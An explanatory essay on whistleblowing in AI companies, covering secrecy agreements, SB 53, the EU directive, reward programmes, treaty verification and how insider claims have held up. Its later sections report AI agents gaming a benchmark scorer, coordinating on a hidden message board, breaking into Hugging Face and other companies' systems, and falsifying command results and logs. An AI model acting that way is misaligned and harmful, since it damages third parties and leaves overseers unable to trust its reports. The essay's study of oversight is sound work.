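The number 50 needs checking too. Many people may have worked on a project without knowing the fact that made it a breach, such as who received the finished model. If only five knew, and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 77% chance that none of them did. Outsiders also see only the reports that leave the company. The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders who took the lack of public complaints as a good sign were mistaken.

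Many people kept OpenAI's exit agreements secret. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed them, and the terms apparently went back to 2017, but the public did not learn of them until 2024. For 500 people to have even a 50% chance of all staying silent, each could have had at most about a 0.14% chance of speaking, or one in 700. The estimate of 500 is uncertain and the signers' decisions were hardly independent, but inferring from their silence that the agreements did not exist would have been a serious mistake.

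### Who speaks and what they can show

Secrecy also affects who comes forward. Kokotajlo could bear losing most of his family's wealth, but a colleague with debts, or a visa that depended on the job, might have known more and said nothing. Former employees can speak more easily than current ones, but their knowledge goes out of date. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He had left about four months earlier, so some of this may have been second-hand.

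Companies usually keep the documents that could settle an accusation. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, the state alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI says it has investigated openly and will keep sharing information with the state.

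That same day OpenAI announced that it would let four outside organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a restriction that one of them, Apollo Research, has accepted. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction is sensible, since Apollo might otherwise publish office rumours as findings. But when the only evidence is an employee's word, OpenAI can keep the substance out of the report by not confirming it. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

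Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can't talk to Apollo in confidence either. If one of them approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack chats. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, a clean report from Apollo would not show that employees had nothing to report.

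A regulator can ask the company to release everyone who worked on a project from their secrecy agreements for its inquiry, and treat an unexplained refusal as a reason to look harder. It can then question some of them privately instead of waiting for volunteers. Suppose it interviews ten of the 50, and each has a 30% chance of admitting to a real breach, since a direct question is harder to avoid than an open invitation to come forward. The chance that all ten would deny a real breach is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten denials would be much better evidence that no breach occurred than the silence of 50 frightened people, unless the company had rehearsed the answers with them, as Biopreparat did with its staff before foreign inspectors arrived.

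## Legal protection and rewards, and the risk of false reports

An employee who is afraid to talk may change her mind if the law protects her job or offers her money. But such laws could also encourage accusations from people who are mistaken or lying, which would make each accusation weaker evidence that a company had crossed a red line.

### Who may report what, and to whom

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists who employees may report to: the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate.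 But the statute protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would not protect a salesperson who found evidence of wrongdoing.

The law also covers few dangers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

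*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), written before California adopted SB 53, describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that its new model could plan cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars. The company releases the model anyway and misrepresents the results. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the law at the time would protect an employee who told the government. SB 53 solves only part of this problem, because the damage would fall far short of its $1 billion threshold. To be protected, the employee would need reason to believe that the attacks could seriously hurt more than 50 people or that the company had broken another part of the statute.

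California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about whether they do. An employee who knows that her company ignored its framework can therefore report a violation of state law, whereas before 2026 she would mostly have been reporting a broken promise.

SB 53 doesn't help the engineer with the three screenshots, because an image generator poses no catastrophic risk of this kind. European law suits her case much better. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026, and it protects people who learned of a violation through their work, including former employees and contractors. She may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. The directive requires a reply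 within seven days and substantive feedback within three months (Ganz and Koch, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, 2026). She may go to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the danger breaks no law. People who suffer retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then sue if the department did not act, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Remedies would include reinstatement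 and double back pay, according to the same page.

The bill would not protect someone who went to a newspaper. AIWI wants to add this protection when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch, in a guide that AIWI published, advise against it on the grounds that it has no precedent in the United States. But the law that protects federal employees already covers some disclosures to the press, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015.

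Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to rush the bill through the Senate in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. The bill does not appear to have passed since, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

Congress could also weaken California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. If the bill removed the duty to follow a published framework, California employees would lose one of the most useful violations they can report. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors is now rewriting it to override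 only weaker state laws.

### Protecting an honest mistake

SB 53, the EU directive and the American bill all protect a person who has reasonable grounds to believe what she reports. According to Ganz and Koch, her grounds are reasonable if a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. This depends on what she could see when she reported, so later discoveries don't change the result.

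Suppose the model went only to a firm that was testing its safeguards, as the manager explained in a channel the engineer could not read. The engineer was wrong about the sale, but most engineers who had seen the dashboard, the test report and the message about the client would have drawn the same conclusion, so her employer is not allowed to punish her. If she had read the manager's explanation and hidden it, a court could find that she did not believe her accusation. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

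A court can find that a whistleblower's belief was reasonable without finding that her employer broke the rules. Suppose 100 employees reasonably believe their employers broke the rules, and 60 of them are right. The law protects all 100, so a regulator who hears that one of them won her case still doesn't know whether she is among the 60. An employee whose report is true can also lose her case because she told a newspaper, or because her job had nothing to do with safety, so a loss doesn't show that the report was false.

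Ganz and Koch also want the law to protect people whatever their motives. This is sensible, because a spiteful employee may have seen a real delivery, and a company could otherwise defeat almost any claim by pointing to an old quarrel. The regulator should still consider motive when judging how much to trust the employee.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and that sacrifice was a sign of his sincerity. Good legal protection slightly weakens this kind of evidence, because a fully protected employee would sacrifice less by speaking out.

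In practice, no law fully protects whistleblowers from the consequences of speaking out. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court awarded double back pay but excluded equity, an engineer would get between about $480,000 and $620,000 for each lost year. That is roughly what she would have earned, with little or nothing extra for a damaged career. Courts would probably count the equity, but Ganz and Koch want this written into the law. They also want whistleblowers whose visas depend on their jobs to get temporary permission to stay in the country.

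### How American reward programmes pay

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the US government's behalf when somebody has defrauded it. The case stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If it does and the case succeeds, the whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines and she wins on her own, she gets 25% to 30%. According to Capitol Releases, Grassley said that whistleblowers helped the government recover $5.3 billion under the law in the 2025 financial year.

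An AI engineer could use the False Claims Act only if her company had cheated the government out of money. The company might do this by selling a model to a federal agency and falsely claiming that the model had passed the safety tests the contract required.

The SEC, the American investment regulator, takes tips and brings any resulting case itself. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that the SEC pays a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects if her original, timely and credible information leads to a successful action with penalties above $1 million. She can stay anonymous if she uses a lawyer. Between 2012 and mid-2025, its whistleblower programme paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. Debevoise reports that awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year and that the SEC complained to Congress about frivolous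 claims for awards.

Both programmes pay only after the government or the whistleblower recovers money. Someone who invents an accusation has to fool investigators, and perhaps a court, before earning anything, and risks prosecution for lying. Curveball, by contrast, could hope for asylum before anyone had confirmed his story.

The same feature makes these programmes a poor fit for many AI red lines. A state that breaks a treaty, or a company that breaks a voluntary promise, may never pay a fine that a whistleblower could share. The EU can impose large fines under the AI Act, but its whistleblower directive offers no rewards.

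### What the studies found

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. To see whether money mattered, the economists looked at health care, where whistleblowers can sue under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

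Rewards may not explain all of this large difference. A hospital billing clerk can see a false invoice herself, while few people at a bank may understand how its accounts hide a loss. The study also showed why employees might want a reward. Of those who could be identified, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given very different duties.

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched employees' allegations in US government records with enforcement actions over false company accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, penalties for the company averaged about $90 million more, guilty executives went to prison for roughly two years longer, and regulators started their cases sooner. The researchers allowed for how serious the frauds were, but employees may still be more likely to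 report fraud that is easy to prove. Most of the cases also began before the SEC's reward programme existed, so the study is stronger evidence that whistleblowers help enforcement than that paying them does.

A 2021 study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos of False Claims Act lawsuits comes closest to testing how payment affects whistleblowing. Federal appeals courts have differed in how generously they interpret the law towards whistleblowers, so the amount whistleblowers can expect to earn varies across the country. Stronger financial incentives were associated with more lawsuits, longer government investigations, and a larger share of lawsuits that the government joined or that were settled.

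In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, the economists Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo reviewed the wider evidence in response to critics such as Britain's financial regulators, who had advised against rewards in 2014 partly because they feared malicious reports. They found little evidence that the American programmes had led to many false accusations, and argued that punishing lies and paying only when a report succeeds discourage them.

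Campaigners sometimes claim more than the research supports. Citing a law review article, Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures are close to those in a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which tips uncovered 39% of cases. Only about half of those tips came from employees, and the survey did not measure how many of those employees would have kept quiet without legal protection.

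### Do rewards breed fabrication?

Answering this properly would require a set of accusations, some made with the prospect of a reward and some without, and knowledge of which ones were true, but none of these studies had such data.

Dyck and his colleagues wanted to study real frauds, so they removed lawsuits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for small sums. Their 216 cases therefore can't show how often employees make things up. They found no sign that health care attracted more frivolous shareholder lawsuits than other industries, but a shareholder lawsuit isn't an employee's tip. Call and his colleagues looked only at cases the government had chosen to bring, so their data leave out any false report that investigators rejected.

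The 2021 study is more informative. If money had mainly attracted liars, the government should have joined a smaller share of the extra lawsuits, but it joined a larger one. This is decent evidence against the strong version of the claim, but not conclusive, because companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the expense of a trial.

Counting tips doesn't help much in estimating how many reports are false. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, but more than 14,000 of them came from two people. Most tips lead nowhere, for reasons that include vagueness, bad luck and subjects outside the SEC's powers as well as dishonesty.

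The data make it unlikely that programmes that pay only when a report succeeds produce many lies that fool the government. They show much less about mistaken or exaggerated reports that investigators quietly discard. Those reports still matter to a regulator who has just received a report and doesn't yet know whether it is accurate.

### How false reports change what an accusation is worth

In a hypothetical company with 2,000 employees, 50 would know if it crossed a red line. If it did, each of those 50 would have a 1% chance of reporting it, and each of the other employees would have a 0.01% chance of making a false accusation. If there were no breach, all 2,000 would have that 0.01% chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently.

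chance of at least one accusation if there is a breach: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.9999¹⁹⁵⁰ = 0.50

chance of at least one if there is not: 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.18

The likelihood ratio is about 2.8. If a reward raises the chance of a true report from 1% to 5%, an accusation's value as evidence depends on how much the reward changes the chance of a false report.

| | At least one accusation, breach | At least one accusation, no breach | Likelihood ratio |
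|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 50% | 18% | 2.8 |
| Reward; false reports rise to 0.05% | 97% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Reward; false reports stay at 0.01% | 94% | 18% | 5.2 |

If the regulator had put the probability of a breach at 5%, an accusation would raise it to about 13% without a reward. With a reward, an accusation would raise it to only 7% if false reports also became five times as common, but to 21% if they did not.

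Multiplying true and false reports by the same number makes an accusation less informative because the chance that a real breach produces an accusation can't exceed 100%. That chance was already fair, whereas the chance of a false accusation had much more room to grow. With these numbers, false reports can roughly double before the ratio falls back to 2.8.

Even in the bad case, the reward has some advantages. The chance that a real breach goes unreported falls from 50% to 3%, and silence becomes stronger evidence that there was no breach, as it does when employees have less to fear. A regulator can also learn from the number of accusations, since a guilty company would draw about 3.5 on average and an innocent company one. But several accusations from people who work in the same office or heard the same rumour should count for little more than one.

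The regulator can also check the details of a complaint, and a false accuser usually can't supply details such as the number of a real delivery record. The main problems with extra false reports are therefore that they take up investigators' time and harm innocent companies if accusations leak, so a regulator that offers rewards needs enough staff to sort the reports. Ganz and Koch add that some of those staff must understand AI.

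### Whistleblowers in proposed AI agreements

Researchers who design international agreements on AI often include whistleblowers because whistleblowing requires no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what states do with large collections of AI chips. Three rely on devices in or attached to the chips, and most of these devices do not yet exist in a form that a hostile state couldn't defeat. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

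Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective". Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. Baker and colleagues' view seems better supported, because almost all the evidence on whistleblower programmes comes from companies in countries with independent courts, whereas a secret state project can choose its staff for loyalty and threaten their families.

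Article X of the draft treaty published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, sets out some of the most detailed provisions for protecting whistleblowers. It would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, as well as their relatives. An international agency would run confidential channels that accept anonymous reports. Secrecy contracts could not prevent a report, member states would offer asylum and safe travel, and punishing a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty.

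Requiring "credible information" is a weakness, because an honest whistleblower can't know in advance what the agency will find credible. A reasonable-belief test would be safer for her. The treaty also relies partly on the accused state to protect the people who accuse it. Asylum abroad is more dependable, but it only helps people who can leave the country, as Vladimir Pasechnik did during a business trip to France.

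Asylum can also tempt people to invent stories, because it is valuable and applicants need it before anyone can check their claims. Withholding it until inspectors confirm those claims would be worse, because it would abandon honest people whose workplaces nobody can enter. Officials who play no part in the investigation should instead decide on asylum according to the danger each applicant faces. The draft mentions incentives but gives no terms for payment. A fixed sum, paid only after the agency had independently confirmed the information, would copy the most useful feature of the American programmes without requiring a fine.

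Under the draft, credible information can lead to a short-notice inspection if a majority of the agency's executive council agrees. The host country must then grant access within 24 hours. The threshold is suitably low for an inspection, which doesn't presume a breach. But the draft allows only 20 such inspections a year in each country unless the council changes the limit. If a country had 30 innocent companies like the one in the bad case above, about 19 would face at least one false accusation. The agency would have to screen out most of these accusations before sending inspectors, or it could waste nearly all its visits.

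Regular contact with inspectors could help with both fear and false reports. If inspectors talk privately with every employee a few times a year, managers can't identify a whistleblower from the list of meetings. The inspectors also learn what normal work at the site looks like, which helps them recognise an invented story. Baker and colleagues warn that interviews work only if accomplices can't lie undetected, and that the lie-detection technology some people hope for could be abused.

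All these schemes depend on people who know what is happening. As AI systems take over more of the research and engineering, a company or state may be able to run a forbidden project with far fewer of them. If only ten people know of a breach and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is about a 60% chance that nobody will. Larger rewards could partly offset this, but a small group is also easier to watch and to pay for its silence.

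Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that would refuse to help violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A state would also have to prove that it was using the version that refuses, and inspectors would again need access to its computers to check.

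## How AI-company insiders' claims have held up

Since 2022, people inside AI companies have accused their employers of anything from cheating on tests to building a conscious machine, and some of these claims can now be checked. Separating reports of events from judgments and forecasts helps here, as it did with the engineer's account of the image generator. Company records can confirm or refute a report that a safety review never took place, but they can't settle whether skipping it was reckless or whether the next model will escape.

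### A chatbot's feelings, a letter and a test in India

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had spent months testing whether LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, would produce hateful or discriminatory text. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient, and he published a transcript in which it described feelings and a fear of being switched off. Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave for breaking confidentiality and fired him in July.

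LaMDA did produce those sentences, though Lemoine had combined several conversations and edited his own questions. He had excellent access, but it hardly helped because there was, and still is, no agreed test for sentience. LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of human fears, so it could have produced such sentences whether or not it felt anything. The transcript was therefore about equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

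In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that before the firing several researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery reportedly involved a project called Q*, whose model could solve school-level math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, but it reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and a letter in an internal message. A source told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough.

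Altman later called the story an "unfortunate leak", which implies that at least part of it was true. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and press reports traced it back to Q*, so the project was real and produced something important. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI concluded that concern about product safety had not caused it. The letter's warning of a threat to humanity was a forecast, and outsiders knew of it only from other people's descriptions, since the letter itself does not appear to have become public.

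Daniel Kokotajlo made a much more specific claim in June 2024, when he and others published the Right to Warn letter. He told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the required approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Kokotajlo had not taken part in the test and had learned of the missing approval from others.

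Microsoft replied that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it changed its account and said it had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, which the safety board had not reviewed beforehand. Microsoft's spokesman may not have known this when he issued the denial, since press offices often get their information second-hand too. But a regulator who had treated the denial as final would have dropped a true allegation.

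In the same interview, Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at about 70%. Microsoft's correction is a good reason to trust him more about what happened at OpenAI and its partners, but it has almost no bearing on his 70% estimate, which depends on how future systems will behave rather than on what he heard at work.

### Anonymous claims about Llama 4 and Pangu

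Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Within days, somebody claiming to have worked on them wrote on a Chinese-language forum that managers, disappointed with the results, had proposed mixing benchmark questions into the training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so a model trained on the questions can score well without being any better. The poster claimed to have resigned over this. Nobody has publicly confirmed the poster's identity. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied the claim about the training data.

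Outsiders soon noticed a different problem. Meta had entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It ranked second, but the version Meta released ranked 32nd when the site tested it. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the version it had entered was experimental, but LMArena complained that the company should have made this clearer.

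In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was very senior, but he had not led the Llama 4 team and had fallen out with Meta over its direction. His account strengthens the suspicion that Meta polished its scores. The separate accusation that Meta trained the model on the test questions remains unresolved.

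Meta could settle the claim by letting an auditor search the training data for benchmark questions. Outsiders can only run a rougher test, by comparing the model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones of equal difficulty. Much higher scores on the old questions would suggest that they were in the training data. But they could have been included by accident, because many are on the web.

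Outsiders could test the accusation about Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE on the model itself. The research group HonestAGI compared the model's parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*, the group found a correlation of 0.927, while comparisons of similar models don't usually exceed 0.7. The group concluded that Huawei had not trained its model independently.

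A self-described Huawei employee then published an account on GitHub, alleging that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken competitors' trained models, first Qwen and then DeepSeek-V3, and passed them off as its own work. Parts of the account are hearsay. For example, the author had only "heard from colleagues" that the team trained its model on dirty data to remove the traces of Qwen.

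Huawei denied that it had built Pangu on another company's model and said it had only used some open-source code, which is common practice. HonestAGI's measurement did not rely on the employee, so it independently corroborates the claim about Qwen, though not the one about DeepSeek. The corroboration is weaker if unrelated models often score as high, and critics argued that HonestAGI's method could produce high scores for them too. The employee's account adds less to HonestAGI's case, because the employee had probably read the analysis before writing it. No neutral laboratory appears to have published a verdict that both sides accept.

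### Gemini's three break-ins

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test of its hacking skills. Google confirmed the report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The testing firm, Irregular, had invented a company and told the model to get information from it, but a real company had the same name. Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service, and it got into the other two companies' systems with login details it found in public online repositories.

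The test system should have been isolated, but somebody had left it connected to the internet. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July and that Google confirmed them publicly only after the Journal asked. Google said it had not announced the break-ins because they caused no damage. It compared them to a bug bounty exercise, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the owner. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities.

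The Journal's source does not appear to have been publicly identified. It could have been someone at Google, at Irregular, at one of the three companies or in the government. The press report was accurate, but the case is not necessarily an example of an AI company's employee making an accurate claim.

Google's confirmation is strong evidence that the break-ins happened, because admitting them was embarrassing. The details in Google's favor need more checking. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said Gemini believed the websites were part of the test. Google also said that Gemini stopped itself in each case before doing further damage and had not acted against its training.

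The model's transcripts and the three companies' server logs could confirm this. But Google and its testing partner, Irregular, have not named the companies or the version of Gemini, so reporters can't ask the victims what they saw. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration by Irregular. That explanation is easier to believe because Irregular acknowledged problems "on our end" and said it had fixed them.

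### Coxon's warning and Axios's two dozen sources

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic about ten days before Google's confirmation, with a warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. Coxon said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He said both companies were "racing" to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and "gambling with our lives". He added that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

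Coxon was well placed to know how his colleagues talked and what his own team was doing. But "racing" and "gambling" are judgments, and his claim that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" is a forecast. His claim about his colleagues' beliefs is the easiest to check, because somebody could ask them. AP reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, but their agreement is not independent evidence of the danger if all three drew their conclusions from the same research.

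Neither company gave AP an immediate comment. Mint notes that Altman did not address Coxon's warning directly but told OpenAI's staff that week that the company might consider slowing its most advanced work. That doesn't confirm the warning, since Altman could favour a slower pace without accepting Coxon's forecast or his view of the companies' motives. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth hacking incident, but that doesn't confirm the warning either, because Coxon had not reported any particular incident.

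Two months later, Axios had many more sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They claimed that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed those models could be released safely. Several of their claims could be checked, but by different means.

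| Claim in the Axios report | Kind | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have much stronger unreleased models | Event | The models, or work they have produced |
| Staff have debated whether to stop releasing new models | Event | Messages, minutes and interviews |
| Some models hide their reasoning or invent cover stories | Event, partly a judgment | Raw transcripts and repeated tests |
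| The models are too dangerous to release | Judgment | Test results, compared with an agreed safety standard |
| Much smarter models will be able to trick people | Forecast | Only later evidence |

Public evidence supports the claim about stronger models. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The claim about cover stories is more serious and much harder to assess, because Mills doesn't identify a model, date or test.

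The companies' replies did not settle these claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's reply suggests the company was worried about its models, but it doesn't confirm that any particular model hid its reasoning.

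Two dozen sources are good evidence that some people in and around these companies are worried, since each can report her own views, but poor evidence of how widespread the worry is. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 2% thought the new models were too dangerous to release, that would still be 200 people, and a persistent reporter could find two dozen of them. If 60% thought so, it would be 6,000 people, and the article might look much the same. An anonymous survey of 100 randomly chosen employees would easily distinguish the two cases, because about 2 would express this fear in the first and about 60 in the second.

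The sources also can't count as two dozen separate confirmations that the models are dangerous, because colleagues read the same test reports and go to the same meetings. A regulator could learn more by asking each source which test result alarmed her, then requesting the records of that test. A source who can't name a test may still be right, but she has given the regulator an opinion rather than a lead to check.

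### METR's six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows what outsiders can learn when a company lets them read its records. OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack, so the inquiry did not test an employee's accusation, but a regulator could use the same method to test one.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as contributors. OpenAI invited them to its San Francisco headquarters for two days from 29 July, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only on the premises, and they stayed until ten each night. Cotra said they learned only on the last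 day how the agents had organised themselves. With only the original two days, their report would probably have been wrong about important things.

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

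OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string. The ExploitGym paper estimates that between 30% and 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible set up a message board on a shared internal server. More than 50 other agents posted there within a few hours, and they soon worked out how to generate the secret strings without doing the exercises.

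The agents wrongly expected an automatic scorer to fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to trick it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 eventually used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal model, called HPIM in the report, did most of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. OpenAI had originally reported that its agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After studying the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that the most common aim was to learn how the scorer worked. A developer needs to know the actual motive to prevent another attack.

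This conclusion depends on transcripts that some of the agents had tried to falsify. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the result of a command. Greenblatt writes that these falsifications were all small tests and easy to notice. The agents also altered some logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the original source of the transcripts during the week studied. Because the agents could not reach that source, it was much stronger evidence than the logs they could edit.

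The investigators could not read so much material in six days without help, so they relied heavily on AI systems, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote that they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied" in some of its analysis, since it had taken part in the events. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. In one case, according to a footnote quoted by a commenter on LessWrong's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an AI reviewer described an agent's deceptive change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no evidence that the reviewer had meant to mislead them. Still, sometimes relying on a model to analyze events it had taken part in was a weakness of the investigation.

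### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the inquiry mostly to 7–13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to noze, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets on 19 July and took over part of the infrastructure for testing models. That account comes from OpenAI, and no outside investigator has checked it. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

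OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted HPIM, so the investigators could not run it to test whether it would behave the same way again in a similar situation. METR had argued in the summer that investigations of serious incidents should establish how an agent's motives arose from its training. In the OpenAI inquiry, the investigators could learn what the agents wrote about their reasons, but little about where those reasons came from.

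The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also outside the inquiry's scope. This matters especially for the reported warning by two OpenAI employees, months before the attack, that monitoring was poor. The attack makes their warning look sensible, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. But the inquiry could not establish what the two employees had told the executives, whether the executives could have fixed the problem, or whether fixing it would have stopped the attack.

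Critics on LessWrong argued that the inquiry should not be called independent, because OpenAI set its terms, could redact the report and could refuse to invite the same people next time. METR took no payment, though OpenAI covered AI use that METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had supported publication and that the collaboration set an important precedent. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

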